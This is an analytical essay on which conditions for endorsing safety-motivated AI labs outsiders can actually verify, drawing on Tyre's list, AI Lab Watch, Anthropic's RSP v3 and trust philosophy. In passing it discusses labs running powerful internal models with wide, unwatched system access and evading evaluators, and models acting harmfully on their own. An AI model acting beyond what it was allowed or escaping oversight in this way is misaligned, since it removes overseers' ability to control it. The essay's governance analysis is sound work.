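# Which conditions on safety-motivated AI labs outsiders can verify

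## The conditions proposed and the outsiders who have to judge them

A safety-motivated lab is a company that develops frontier AI, meaning models at or near the best that exist, and gives reducing AI risk as a main reason for doing so. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the clearest example. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have long given related reasons for their work.

Many people who worry about AI accept this rationale only if a lab meets certain conditions, which are things it has to do or be for its frontier work to be justified. Most of these people do not work at the labs, so they have to judge from outside whether a lab meets the conditions.

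### Why anyone accepts the rationale, and why only under conditions

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, calls the company's strategy a "calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who focus on safety at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. It also argues that commercial success pays for research on frontier models and brings influence over policy and industry norms.

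The research side of the case goes back to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which argued that the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that if large models are very dangerous, convincing evidence of it will come only from working on them. It also conceded that such research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

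That difficulty is most of the case against safety-motivated labs. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours says that the great majority of roles at these companies hasten the arrival of systems nobody yet knows how to make safe. It also thinks a responsible company could do a great deal of good, for instance by setting safety practices that rivals copy, or by warning the world credibly about dangers in its own models. But the argument for helping a careful company move faster, it says, works only for someone who believes that a particularly responsible company exists. Some people hold that work that speeds up AI is wrong until there is a plan to make AI safe, so no list of conditions will persuade them.

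Defenders of such labs also express uncertainty. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he was taking a job at the company. He judged Anthropic to be good for the world in expectation, mainly because frontier companies are well placed to do certain useful things, such as sharing credible evidence of danger, and Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He thought the value of this outweighed the harm Anthropic does by adding to the race, but he was less sure than he would have liked that the company was good on balance. The calculated bet therefore assumes that the lab is more careful than whoever would otherwise hold its place, and by enough to outweigh the racing it adds. The proposed conditions are attempts to define what "more careful" has to mean.

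### Tyre's list

The fullest short list of conditions comes from Eli Tyre's *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk happens. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) Tyre largely accepts the arguments that superintelligent AI, far beyond human ability, would probably end up with dangerous aims, but he doubts they are the kind of evidence that would get the world to adopt a moratorium. He wants better evidence from experiments that train many variants of a model, branching from saved checkpoints, to see which differences in training lead to which behaviour. His toy example is that almost every lab's model answers "octopus" when asked to name its favourite animal in one word. He would like to find out which stage of training produces that answer,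 and then study lying and resistance to shutdown in the same way.

Experiments like these need a lab's staff, computers and money, and perhaps a frontier lab's. Tyre is unsure about that last step. He weakly guesses that models at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, would teach most of what he wants to learn, for tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year rather than billions. Still, the reasoning left him warmer towards "the idea of Anthropic", which he keeps apart from the actual company, and it led him to ask what a lab would have to be like for him to endorse it. His answer comes to seven things:

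- Executives say, in most of their interviews and nearly all their testimony to government, that superintelligence could destroy the world and that they do not confidently know how to build it safely. If that is still so when it is near, they add, every company must pause frontier development, and they plan to ask the government for a global pause. The company also tries to get other labs to join in the statement.
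- Staff prepare for a pause. Each new employee hears on joining that the default plan is to stop at some point and that their shares may then lose much of their value, and "when do we brake?" is ordinary conversation in the office.
- A body with no financial stake, such as a board whose members own no equity, decides if and when to pause. Its members understand how AI could cause catastrophe and can assess frontier work technically. The leadership keeps publishing its current thinking, explicitly non-binding, on which capabilities would be dangerous.
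- The company has a reputation for honesty and for keeping its commitments. It may have trade secrets, and it may hold back information that it thinks would do harm.
- It has a broadly good record of deploying its present models responsibly, and it owns up to mistakes and corrects them.
- Its security is good enough to stop other companies and other countries from stealing its research or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
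- It has consistently shown good, though not perfect, judgement.

Tyre added the last two after publishing. The one about judgement followed an exchange with a reader who wanted a more specific condition, that a lab be able, during a pause, to put more than half its computing power into safety work and move more than half its capabilities researchers onto it. Tyre thought these were good suggestions but would not insist on them. He replied that people inside the company would know far more than he did, and that some choices that look obvious from outside make no sense to insiders. He needed confidence that they would decide well. This is reasonable, but it made the list harder to check. Somebody with access could look up how much computing power goes to safety, but to assess a lab's judgement they would have to evaluate a long run of decisions, many of which the public never hears about.

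Tyre deliberately omits the familiar demand that a lab promise it would stop now if every other leading developer did, because where to stop is a matter of judgement and further scaling has scientific value.

In a note at the top of the list, Tyre says that it describes a hypothetical lab and that he is not evaluating Anthropic or any other lab. But he did assess some real labs in the comments under *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*, after a reader asked for scores for five companies. He answered that he had set out the minimum for running such a lab to be morally acceptable, with no partial credit for coming close, just as someone who steals a million dollars is as much a criminal as someone who steals a billion. The only condition he thought any lab plausibly met was the deployment record. In his view Anthropic and Google DeepMind reasonably met it and xAI, OpenAI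 and Meta did not, though he had not followed the matter very closely. On security, he guessed that no lab could hold off a nation state, then added that he did not know enough to say. He felt able to judge individual labs only on their deployment record, the one condition that anyone with an account can partly observe.

### Conditions from other lists

Zach Stein-Perlman wrote *What AI companies should do* for AI Lab Watch, his project for tracking the labs' safety practices. It lists what labs that are already responsible should do on their own, even though this would make them somewhat less competitive. Three of the items go beyond Tyre's.

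He wants labs to have what he calls extreme security optionality. A lab need not yet operate under security that could withstand the most determined state attackers, but it should be able to switch to it within about three months. The switch should require no more than roughly $10 billion to set up, another $10 billion a year to run, and a 75% slowdown in research. By the time AI can triple the pace of AI research, the lab should also be presenting its risk assessments and deployment plans to outside auditors, who would publish a summary, their doubts and an overall estimate of the risk. He also wants a lab's leaders to describe the worst plausible outcome from AI and state how likely they think it is.

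To let outsiders check a lab's security, Stein-Perlman suggests that the lab publish its security goals and perhaps some supporting evidence, such as a summary by hired testers who have tried to break in, with sensitive details removed. Tyre's talk with each new employee would give outsiders no such evidence.

Stein-Perlman, writing for responsible labs, does not confidently recommend that they make it easier for staff to blow the whistle to outsiders, because some ways of doing so have significant downsides and the benefits are smaller the more responsible the lab is. This reasoning works for insiders who know their lab is responsible, but outsiders would have to determine whether it is before exempting it, and whistleblowers might have helped them do that.

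The labs have also proposed conditions for themselves. In 2023 Anthropic said it planned to make "externally legible commitments" to develop models above a certain capability level only if safety standards could be met, and to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. The company and many of its critics therefore largely agreed, at least initially, that outsiders should be able to check.

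### Who the outsiders are

An outsider is anyone whom the lab neither employs nor controls. That takes in people with very different views of the same company.

A member of the general public can read what the lab publishes and files, read what others report about it, and use its products. Even a diligent reader can't judge much from these sources. In the 2023 version of *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, 80,000 Hours counted OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as reasonably inclined towards safety, but found it hard to tell from outside which of them was managing the balance well, and was not confident enough to recommend one over another.

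Journalists can question executives and win the confidence of staff, but questioning alone yields mostly statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune in an interview that safety was still the company's highest-level focus and that businesses value trust and reliability. Both remarks may well be true, but a chief executive who cared only about selling to businesses would also have had good reason to make them.

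Investors can ask for figures and plans before they invest, but they usually promise confidentiality, and afterwards they own part of the lab they are judging. Regulators can sometimes demand documents that nobody else can see, within the limits of their remit. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic filed a confidential draft registration for a stock-market listing on 1 June 2026, a week after completing a $65 billion funding round. Officials at the US Securities and Exchange Commission could read that draft, but the public could not. Their job is to check whether investors get a fair account of the business, not whether its models are safe. Contracted evaluators have the closest access to the models, under agreements with the lab that may also govern what they can publish.

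Someone who knows one part of a company well may know little about another. Carlsmith was about to start work at Anthropic and had negotiated with the company over what he would be free to write, but he noted that he did not know the details of its policy advocacy.

### What a lab is and what it does

Economists distinguish two ways in which one party to a deal can know more than the other. An insurer faces hidden information when it does not know how healthy an applicant is, and hidden action when it cannot see whether an insured customer leaves the front door unlocked. A lab's hidden information is what its leaders want and what they would sacrifice for safety. Its hidden action is what it does out of sight in its data centres, internal tests and boardroom.

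Both appeared in June 2026, when Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*. The company proposed that leading labs in several countries slow or pause frontier training together, provided that each could verify that the others had done so. According to Fudan University's analysis, a company could announce that it had slowed down and carry on internally, because training can run unseen in private data centres and outsiders can hardly detect a new algorithm. This is hidden action, which better monitoring could in principle expose.

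The dispute over Anthropic's motives was about hidden information. The company said the pause would allow time for safety research and for institutions to adapt. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that it was using talk of risk to bring in rules that would hold back cheaper open-source competitors. Others pointed to the stock-market filing three days earlier. Monitoring every data centre in the world would show who was training models, but not why Anthropic had proposed the pause.

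Tyre's list addresses both problems, sometimes in a single item. For example, outsiders can't tell whether executives with large shareholdings would call a halt. He proposes giving the decision to people who would lose no money by halting, so that less depends on the executives' character.

### Safety as a credence good

In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni coined the term "credence qualities" for qualities of a product that buyers cannot judge even after use, or can judge only at great expense. Buyers can see the colour of a coat before they pay, and can judge the taste of tinned fish by eating it. But in Darby and Karni's example, a patient whose appendix has been removed feels much the same afterwards whether or not the organ was diseased. Goods whose value lies mainly in credence qualities are called credence goods.

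The safety of frontier AI is largely a credence good, one whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it. Someone who has used a model for a year without mishap cannot tell whether the lab was careful, the lab was lucky, or the model was too weak to do much harm. Anthropic similarly argued in 2023 that a world in which AI safety is practically impossible might look like one in which it is easy until very powerful systems exist. After an appendectomy, a pathologist can at least examine the appendix to see whether it was diseased. Judging a lab's contribution to avoiding a catastrophe would require a comparison with a world in which the lab did not exist, which nobody can observe.

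Darby and Karni, who studied fraud, observed that the temptation to commit it is strongest when the same person diagnoses the fault and sells the repair. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has made a similar complaint about Anthropic. According to Fudan University, he called its approach "fear-based marketing" and likened it to playing up a danger before selling the remedy. Anthropic does assess the dangers of its own models, design the safeguards and sell the result, but so does OpenAI.

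Some items on Tyre's list are easier for outsiders to judge. People who use a chatbot can notice when it flatters them or refuses to admit a mistake, so they can check this part of the deployment record themselves. Ordinary use doesn't show whether a lab is secure against a foreign intelligence service, because a successful thief has good reason to hide the theft.

### What counts as verifying

Verifying a claim means finding evidence that would probably look different if the claim were false. This is a weaker standard than proof, which outsiders will almost never have. Evidence that merely fits the claim is not enough, because a great deal of evidence fits false claims just as well.

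Tyre's first condition is that executives keep telling the public that a pause will probably be necessary. Outsiders can easily verify this by reading transcripts of the executives' interviews and testimony. But even many such transcripts do little to verify the related claim that the executives intend to pause, because an executive who doesn't intend to could give the same interview, word for word, as one who does.

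Security is harder to judge. The lack of any reported theft of a lab's weights is weak evidence that they are secure, because the lab might have missed a theft or kept it quiet. A report by testers who tried to break in is better evidence, since its findings would be different if they had got in easily. But this is true only if the lab could not pick lenient testers or suppress a bad result, so outsiders need to know how the report came to be published as well as what it contains.

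The example also shows that verification depends on who is doing it. An auditor can verify something by reading the testers' full findings, but a newspaper reader who sees a one-page summary has to trust the auditor, the testers and the company that released it. Outsiders can check some conditions from the public record and others only with access to the lab. They can't check some conditions even with access, probably including whether a board would stop a profitable company when no competitor had stopped, unless that situation arises.

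## Deciding whether to test a lab's sincerity or only its behaviour

An outsider can test what a lab does, whatever its reasons (a behaviour test), or whether it holds the aims it professes (a sincerity test). Suppose a lab's chief executive tells a legislature that the company will pause if its models become too dangerous. An outsider could test the lab's behaviour by waiting to see what it does when such a model arrives, or test its sincerity by trying to work out now whether the chief executive means it.

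The choice determines what evidence is worth collecting. An outsider who only needs to know how labs behave can ignore the argument over why Anthropic proposed a joint pause in June 2026 and instead check whether any lab has slowed down.

### The case for behaviour alone

A food inspector measures the temperature of a restaurant's fridge and does not ask whether the chef cares about the customers. The case for judging labs in the same way runs as follows:

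1. A lab causes harm only through what it does or fails to do.
2. Outsiders cannot observe a lab's motives.
3. Good rules constrain insincere labs as well as sincere ones.
4. Therefore, outsiders do not need to know whether a lab is sincere.

A lab causes harm only through its conduct, but outsiders mostly want to know what it will do next. Two labs with identical records may act differently the first time safety costs a year's revenue, and their motives are among the few things an outsider could use to predict which would accept the loss. A food inspector can wait for a bad reading, because a warm fridge makes a few people ill and the inspector can then close the kitchen. If a lab's first serious failure could be a catastrophe, waiting for that failure is a poor way to judge the lab.

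Nobody can see a motive, but courts routinely infer intentions from conduct, and some acts require such a large sacrifice that a lab would be unlikely to perform them for show. However, many of the acts outsiders can see could come from either good or bad motives.

In February Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks. The new version dropped several firm commitments. Most readers had understood the old one to require the company to protect its models' weights against state-backed thieves once the models reached a certain level of capability. Holden Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), explained why he had led the change. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching that level within two years, and he saw no plausible way to have such security by then without pausing, perhaps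 for years, or doing something equally drastic. He did not think Anthropic slowing down like this was a good idea. A sincere lab with these beliefs would change the policy, but so would an insincere lab that wanted to keep selling its models.

The premise about rules holds only when a rule covers the situation, somebody would notice a breach, and the lab would face consequences for it. Then rules can achieve a lot, even in a lab full of well-meaning people. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak (to trick out of their safeguards) for certain dangerous uses. This took work from many departments with different priorities and views of what was dangerous, and he believes it would not have happened without something very like the policy.

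But a rule can also give a lab reasons to avoid triggering it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic justified the new version partly by saying that the old one had created this incentive. Reaching a higher capability threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that it had reached one. Karnofsky adds that when staff find a safeguard unreasonable, they may work hard to meet its literal requirements but neglect its purpose. In both cases, an outsider who checked only the paperwork might see full compliance.

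### Why promises run out

No promise can cover every situation, and outsiders cannot see much of what a lab does. The argument for testing sincerity is that what the lab wants will decide how it acts when no rule applies and nobody is watching.

Even a simple errand can require discretion. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier describes a parent who trusts a child to post an important letter in the box on the corner. She notes that on Inauguration Day in Washington, the mailboxes were sealed as a security precaution. A child who finds the box sealed has to choose between looking for another one and taking the letter home, and the parent's instructions no longer help. Knowing why the letter matters, and wanting it to arrive, helps the child decide.

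AI policies have had a similar problem. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea for them in 2023, says they relied too much on tests to show when a model had become dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter protections because it no longer felt able to show convincingly that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, despite much work, including a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky now says the original plan was mistaken in assuming a single threshold, which labs would cross early enough to hold back and with evidence strong enough to give a campaign for global action a realistic chance.

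Karnofsky concludes that a rigid commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing if the people who wrote it foresaw the future well, and harder to do the right thing if they did not. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a critical commentary on the change, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic now offers "only statements of intent", and that people can either trust its leaders to make good decisions or not. If Karnofsky is right that nobody can yet write good rigid promises about AI, outsiders have fewer rules to rely on. What the leaders want then matters more, which gives outsiders more reason to test the leaders' sincerity.

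Someone who favours behaviour tests can reply that a rule need not foresee every situation, because it can specify who will decide and what they must disclose. Tyre's proposal to let people without equity decide about pausing is one such rule. It helps, but outsiders still have to ask what motives those people have.

Much of a lab's conduct is hidden today, though how much varies with the access the lab gives. That hidden conduct depends on the lab's competence as well as its motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* lists competence alongside willingness among the things people count on when they trust someone. A lab that badly wants to avoid a disaster may still fail to recognise one coming, and a sincerity test would not reveal this weakness.

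### Relying on a lab and trusting it

Baier's essay is best known for separating trust from mere reliance. In her view, trusting people means depending on their good will, but we can rely on people whose motives have nothing to do with us. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

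She also imagines a shop where someone has poisoned the food. Customers may rely on the shopkeeper to take precautions because he cares about his profits. They may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least while this does not stop him from making more money. An AI company's customers can similarly rely on it to prevent failures that would lose it business, and they need its good will mainly where safety and profit conflict. Many of the proposed conditions for labs, such as readiness to pause, concern those conflicts.

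The philosopher Katherine Hawley argued that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of a person who reliably brings too much lunch to work. A colleague could plan on eating the leftovers, but this would be reliance rather than trust, because nobody has committed to providing them. Hawley thought good will was the wrong thing to look for. In a 2014 paper quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she wrote that being trustworthy in some respect requires only acting in accordance with one's commitment, "regardless of motive". On this view, a lab that keeps its safety promises for fear of lawsuits could be as trustworthy as one that keeps them out of concern for humanity, and testing its behaviour would be enough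 to establish that it is trustworthy.

In *Trusting groups*, Bennett (2023) objects with the example of a forgetful friend. She promises to join someone at the pub and forgets, but turns up anyway because she made the same promise to another member of the party. She has done what she promised, but this is no evidence that she is trustworthy. Similarly, a lab might promise to hold back a model until it has finished its safety tests, and then hold it back because it is short of computer chips. An outsider who took this as evidence that the lab keeps its promises would be too confident about its next promise, made when chips are plentiful. So motives can matter even to someone who only wants to predict behaviour.

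Hawley later doubted whether anyone can trust an organisation, as opposed to relying on it. Bennett thinks people can, because organisations make commitments, act on them and respond to reasons. He describes someone who disapproves of drug companies driven only by profit but is happy to rely on them to develop a vaccine quickly. He also points out that an organisation may be so dysfunctional that it thwarts the good people who work there. A lab's sincerity is therefore distinct from its chief executive's. To test the lab's sincerity, someone would have to find out whether its professed aims affect its decisions, for example whether an objection from the safety team has ever delayed a product that was otherwise ready.

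### Is a broken promise evidence of bad faith?

In late November 2025 Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, published a LessWrong post calling the company untrustworthy. He described what he saw as gaps between what its leaders said and what they did on regulation, governance and written safety commitments. He also cited disputed private assurances that the company would not push the AI frontier forward. He asked Anthropic's staff how likely they would be to see all this if their leaders were what they appeared to be.

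One commenter agreed that somebody should collect such evidence but disliked how Samin had used it. The commenter argued that lab leaders sometimes need to change their minds, so a gap between their words and deeds does not necessarily show deceit. In the commenter's view, good critics name a standard of behaviour and show that a company has breached it. "Untrustworthy" is too vague unless the critic says whether the comparison is with other AI labs, companies in general or some other standard. Samin had also written that Anthropic was now about as focused on commerce as OpenAI. The commenter replied that both companies sell products but might still differ greatly in how they divide their staff, computing power and executives' time.

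Another participant answered that intent was irrelevant. They said Anthropic had made explicit statements and then violated them, and the useful question was whether to expect it to keep future commitments when it had incentives to break them. They argued that guessing at the psychology of strangers would not answer this.

The request for a standard seems right for either test, because nobody can check whether a lab is untrustworthy until someone says what would count as untrustworthy. Anyone can check a lab against a specific standard, such as announcing changes to its published safety policy when it makes them.

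The reply is also right that broken promises matter whatever the reason. If a lab changes its mind every year, outsiders can't rely on its promises for longer than that, even if each change is sincere. But the reason helps predict which promises the lab will break next. A lab that drops commitments when it learns that they don't reduce risk will probably keep the ones that do, while a lab that drops them when they become burdensome will keep only the easy ones. Outsiders can look for this difference without assessing anyone's psychology, by comparing the promises a lab has dropped with those it has kept even when that was difficult.

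Samin argued that if Anthropic's leaders were simply learning, their views would shift in various directions, but that the shifts had consistently made the company less constrained. This is some evidence of bad faith, but a sincere lab might also drift in one direction if competition kept getting fiercer. A critic's list of changes may also leave out some that went the other way.

### Intentions, commitments and vows

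Part of the disagreement is about what the lab promised. In an earlier LessWrong discussion of the same private assurances, one participant noted that it is often hard to tell apart a current intention, a commitment that extreme events might override, and a solemn vow. A lab that says it currently intends to stay behind the frontier has not broken its word if it changes its mind a year later, though it should tell the people it knows are counting on it. A lab that abandons a commitment has to be able to point to the extreme event that justified doing so, while no event excuses breaking a vow.

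It is hard to say how firm a commitment the old Responsible Scaling Policy was. Anthropic could always revise it, and a clause that Mowshowitz quotes let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was passing a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Karnofsky says the policy never bound Anthropic irrevocably, but he concedes that people could easily get that impression and that Anthropic is responsible for it. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* cited an early description of such policies, in which labs would delay development "if needed" to get safeguards ready in time. The commenter granted that this did not explicitly mean pausing alone, but thought it would be odd to read in an unspoken exception for when other labs were not delaying. By 2026 Anthropic was relying on something close to that exception. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral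 commitments did not seem to make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

To predict what a lab will do, an outsider should treat each statement as the weakest promise its wording allows, because the lab may well read it that way once the promise becomes inconvenient. Whether to blame the lab is a separate question, which depends partly on what the lab knew others believed. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and whom Mowshowitz quotes, separates these judgements. He thinks that the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but also that people should hold the company to account for breaking its promises.

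A participant in the earlier discussion suggested that a lab could promise to follow a policy until changing it, and to tell everyone clearly when it does. The lab could still weaken the policy, but outsiders could check whether it had kept its word without knowing its motives.

### A sincere lab with poor judgement and an insincere lab under watch

Imagine two labs, Aster and Birch. Aster's leaders are sincere and would give up a year's revenue to prevent a disaster, but they have poor judgement. They rely on a safety test of whether a model will answer questions about weapons, and have not considered that the model might do harm while carrying out tasks on its own. Because they know they mean well, they have little patience with outsiders who raise this. They may also decide that the world needs them at the frontier, and speed up. Baier describes a babysitter who decides that the nursery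 would look better purple and starts painting it. Despite his good will, he is not a trustworthy babysitter, because nobody entrusted him with decorating the nursery.

Birch's leaders care only about money. The law requires certain tests before any release, an outside evaluator runs them in Birch's offices, and the fine for cheating is larger than the profit from it. The public can therefore rely on Birch to do the tests properly. Birch then trains a model only for internal use, and the model greatly speeds up its research. Neither the law nor the evaluator's contract covers unreleased models, so Birch gives this one wide access to its systems and tells nobody. It also lobbies to keep the law as it is. Aster would probably have told someone about such a model if it had recognised that there was something to report.

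Which lab is safer depends on what share of their important decisions someone watches. Suppose that Aster gets 20% of its decisions badly wrong, watched or not, and that Birch gets 5% wrong when watched and 50% wrong when unwatched. If *c* is the share of decisions that someone watches, Birch's overall rate of bad decisions is 0.05*c* + 0.5(1 − *c*), which is lower than Aster's 0.2 only when *c* is more than two thirds. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats all decisions as equally important. If the worst dangers come from models that labs use only internally, Birch could still be the more dangerous lab even if someone watches nine tenths of its decisions, because the unwatched tenth might include the decisions about those models.

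More rules and outside access would make Birch safer, at least until it found something they did not cover. They would help Aster only if the people writing the rules and monitoring the lab had better judgement than Aster.

### Which test fits which condition

Testing a lab's behaviour is enough for a condition if someone can say in advance what would break it, someone independent of the lab would probably notice a breach, and a breach would hurt the lab more than it helped. If any of these is missing, it is usually best to fix the condition by writing it more precisely, giving an evaluator access to the lab, or raising the penalty. Outsiders need to test the lab's sincerity on conditions they cannot fix, and they should assess its competence at the same time.

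Most public conditions, meaning those anyone can check from published or officially filed material, need only a behaviour test. One is Tyre's demand that executives keep warning of the danger in interviews and testimony. If the warnings are useful because they inform governments, they are useful even from an executive who does not believe them. But unless the executives mean them, the warnings are not evidence that the lab will pause.

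Access-dependent conditions, which can be checked only with non-public information, also call for a test of the lab's behaviour, but an evaluator or regulator has to carry it out. Until one does, a belief that the lab means well is a temporary substitute, and a poor one for conditions such as security, because good intentions do not prevent theft.

Sincerity matters most for conditions about what a lab would do in a situation that hasn't happened yet, such as whether it would stop when no competitor had stopped. Some conditions, such as Stein-Perlman's demand that labs be ready to switch to extreme security, require testing both sincerity and behaviour. An auditor could inspect the plans, budget and equipment, but whether the lab would make the switch and accept much slower research depends on what its leaders want.

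## Breaking a condition into claims that can be checked

Most of the proposed conditions combine several claims, and outsiders can usually check only some of those claims. Until someone separates them, two people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether a lab is "ready to pause".

### The 2020 work on verifiable claims

The idea of judging AI developers claim by claim goes back at least to 2020. By then many companies had published ethics principles, but outsiders had little way to tell whether the companies followed them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) proposed ways for developers to make claims that others could check. Dozens of people from universities, research institutes and companies contributed, including Jack Clark and Amanda Askell, who were then at OpenAI and later joined Anthropic.

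"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" defines a verifiable claim as a statement that is precise enough to be falsifiable and whose likelihood of being true can be assessed with evidence and arguments. Its examples of claims a developer might make range from keeping to "the data usage protocols we have specified" to acting "in a way that aligns with society's interests". An auditor could check the first against the developer's data logs, but it is hard to say what would count as a breach of the second.

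The paper drew on a method from safety engineering called Claims, Arguments and Evidence, which is widely used in aviation, nuclear power and defence. Engineers start with a top-level claim, such as "this power plant is safe", and break it into smaller ones. They give evidence for each and explain why the evidence supports it. Anything they assert without justification counts as an assumption.

Engineers often break a condition into checkable claims because a regulator will refuse a certificate until it finds their case convincing. Outsiders judging an AI lab rarely have that power, so they also have to ask who holds the evidence and whether the lab could have produced it without meeting the condition. Brundage and colleagues accepted that some important claims cannot be verified, so outsiders will still have to rely on some assumptions.

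### The sorting procedure

An outsider can sort a condition in six steps:

1. State the condition as a claim with an actor and a date. "Labs should be careful with new models" might become "from March, this lab's chief executive will approve no release until outside testers have reported".
2. Split the claim into parts that could be true or false separately. In this example, the testers have to be independent, they have to report before the release, and the chief executive has to wait for them.
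3. For each part, work out what record would exist if it were true.
4. Find out who holds that record.
5. Ask whether the lab could produce the same record if the part were false. If it could, look for a record that would be harder to fake, and find out who holds that one.
6. Grade the part as public, access-dependent or unconfirmable. An unconfirmable part is one that even full access would not settle, usually because it concerns motives or what would have happened otherwise.

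If a condition needs all its parts to be true, confirming it is as hard as confirming its hardest part. But one false part is enough to refute it, so it makes sense to check the public parts first, even when nobody could ever confirm the whole condition.

The wording in the first step determines which records to look for. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. These are different claims, because a lab could hold back a release while it continued to train the model and use it internally. Anthropic's customers would notice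 if it broke a pause in releases, but probably not if it broke a pause in training.

### A worked example: stopping when models become too dangerous

Many people want to know whether a lab will stop if its models become too dangerous. This condition doesn't specify when it applies, who decides, what they would stop or how much danger is too much. A checkable version might specify all four: "From January 2027, the lab's executives will halt the training of any model that crosses the danger threshold in its published policy, until the safeguards the policy requires are in place."

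The lab must first have published a policy with such a threshold and a promise to halt. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but not development.

Anthropic was one of the eight. According to GovAI, its first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July still has thresholds, but crossing one does not in itself oblige the company to stop. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed in two situations, both involving models able to automate AI research. In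 the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make a strong case that their models are safe, and its own precautions fall short of theirs. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. Readers of the policy can therefore see that Anthropic has not made the unconditional promise in the example.

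AI Lab Watch recommends conditional promises for measures that would be burdensome and ineffective if one lab took them alone, but it also wants the lab to explain how it could get assurance about the others. In its policy, Anthropic relies on its own best judgement for this and acknowledges that it will often lack the information. An outsider checking the promise would therefore also have to judge whether Anthropic had assessed its rivals honestly, which would require inside access.

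The second part of the example is that the lab tests its models honestly against the threshold. This is access-dependent because the lab holds the evidence, which includes test results, notes on how hard the testers tried to bring out each model's abilities, and a list of the models they tested. The lab can publish a summary, but it could publish much the same summary after weak tests. It could also deceive outside auditors about which model they were testing. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage hopes that rewards for whistleblowers would expose this and other abuses.

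Even people with access may not check the quality of a lab's safety tests. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. Under the policy, this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the company published every risk report on time without assessing whether the tests behind them were any good. A fuller external review is compulsory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, asks for it, or if Anthropic itself has concluded that a model can automate AI research and the public report leaves out important information. If poor testing led the company to miss that threshold, the second condition would not trigger a review.

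Third, somebody must be able to order the halt. This is partly public, because the labs publish who makes such decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development. The board and the Trust must also approve the risk report when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers would pose anyway. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

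Tyre wanted a financially disinterested board to make the initial decision, and these documents are enough to show that neither company has arranged this. They do not show whether the directors would overrule the executives, or would hear of a problem early enough to do so. Someone would have to see the board's papers and minutes to judge that.

The last part is that the executives would go through with a halt even if it cost them a great deal. No record of this can exist in advance. Their private messages might make it more or less believable, but people do not always know what they would do with billions of dollars at stake. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Because this promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, it would be very hard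 to show that they had broken it.

Outsiders therefore can't confirm that a lab is willing to stop until that willingness is tested, and a test is good evidence only about stops that would set the lab back by a similar amount. OpenAI's willingness was tested in summer 2026. Its policy had committed it to pausing development when a model reached the "Critical" threshold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 7 August the company determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached this threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. The largest planned run was still on hold. Some work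 on Astra met new security requirements, but a significant amount stayed paused.

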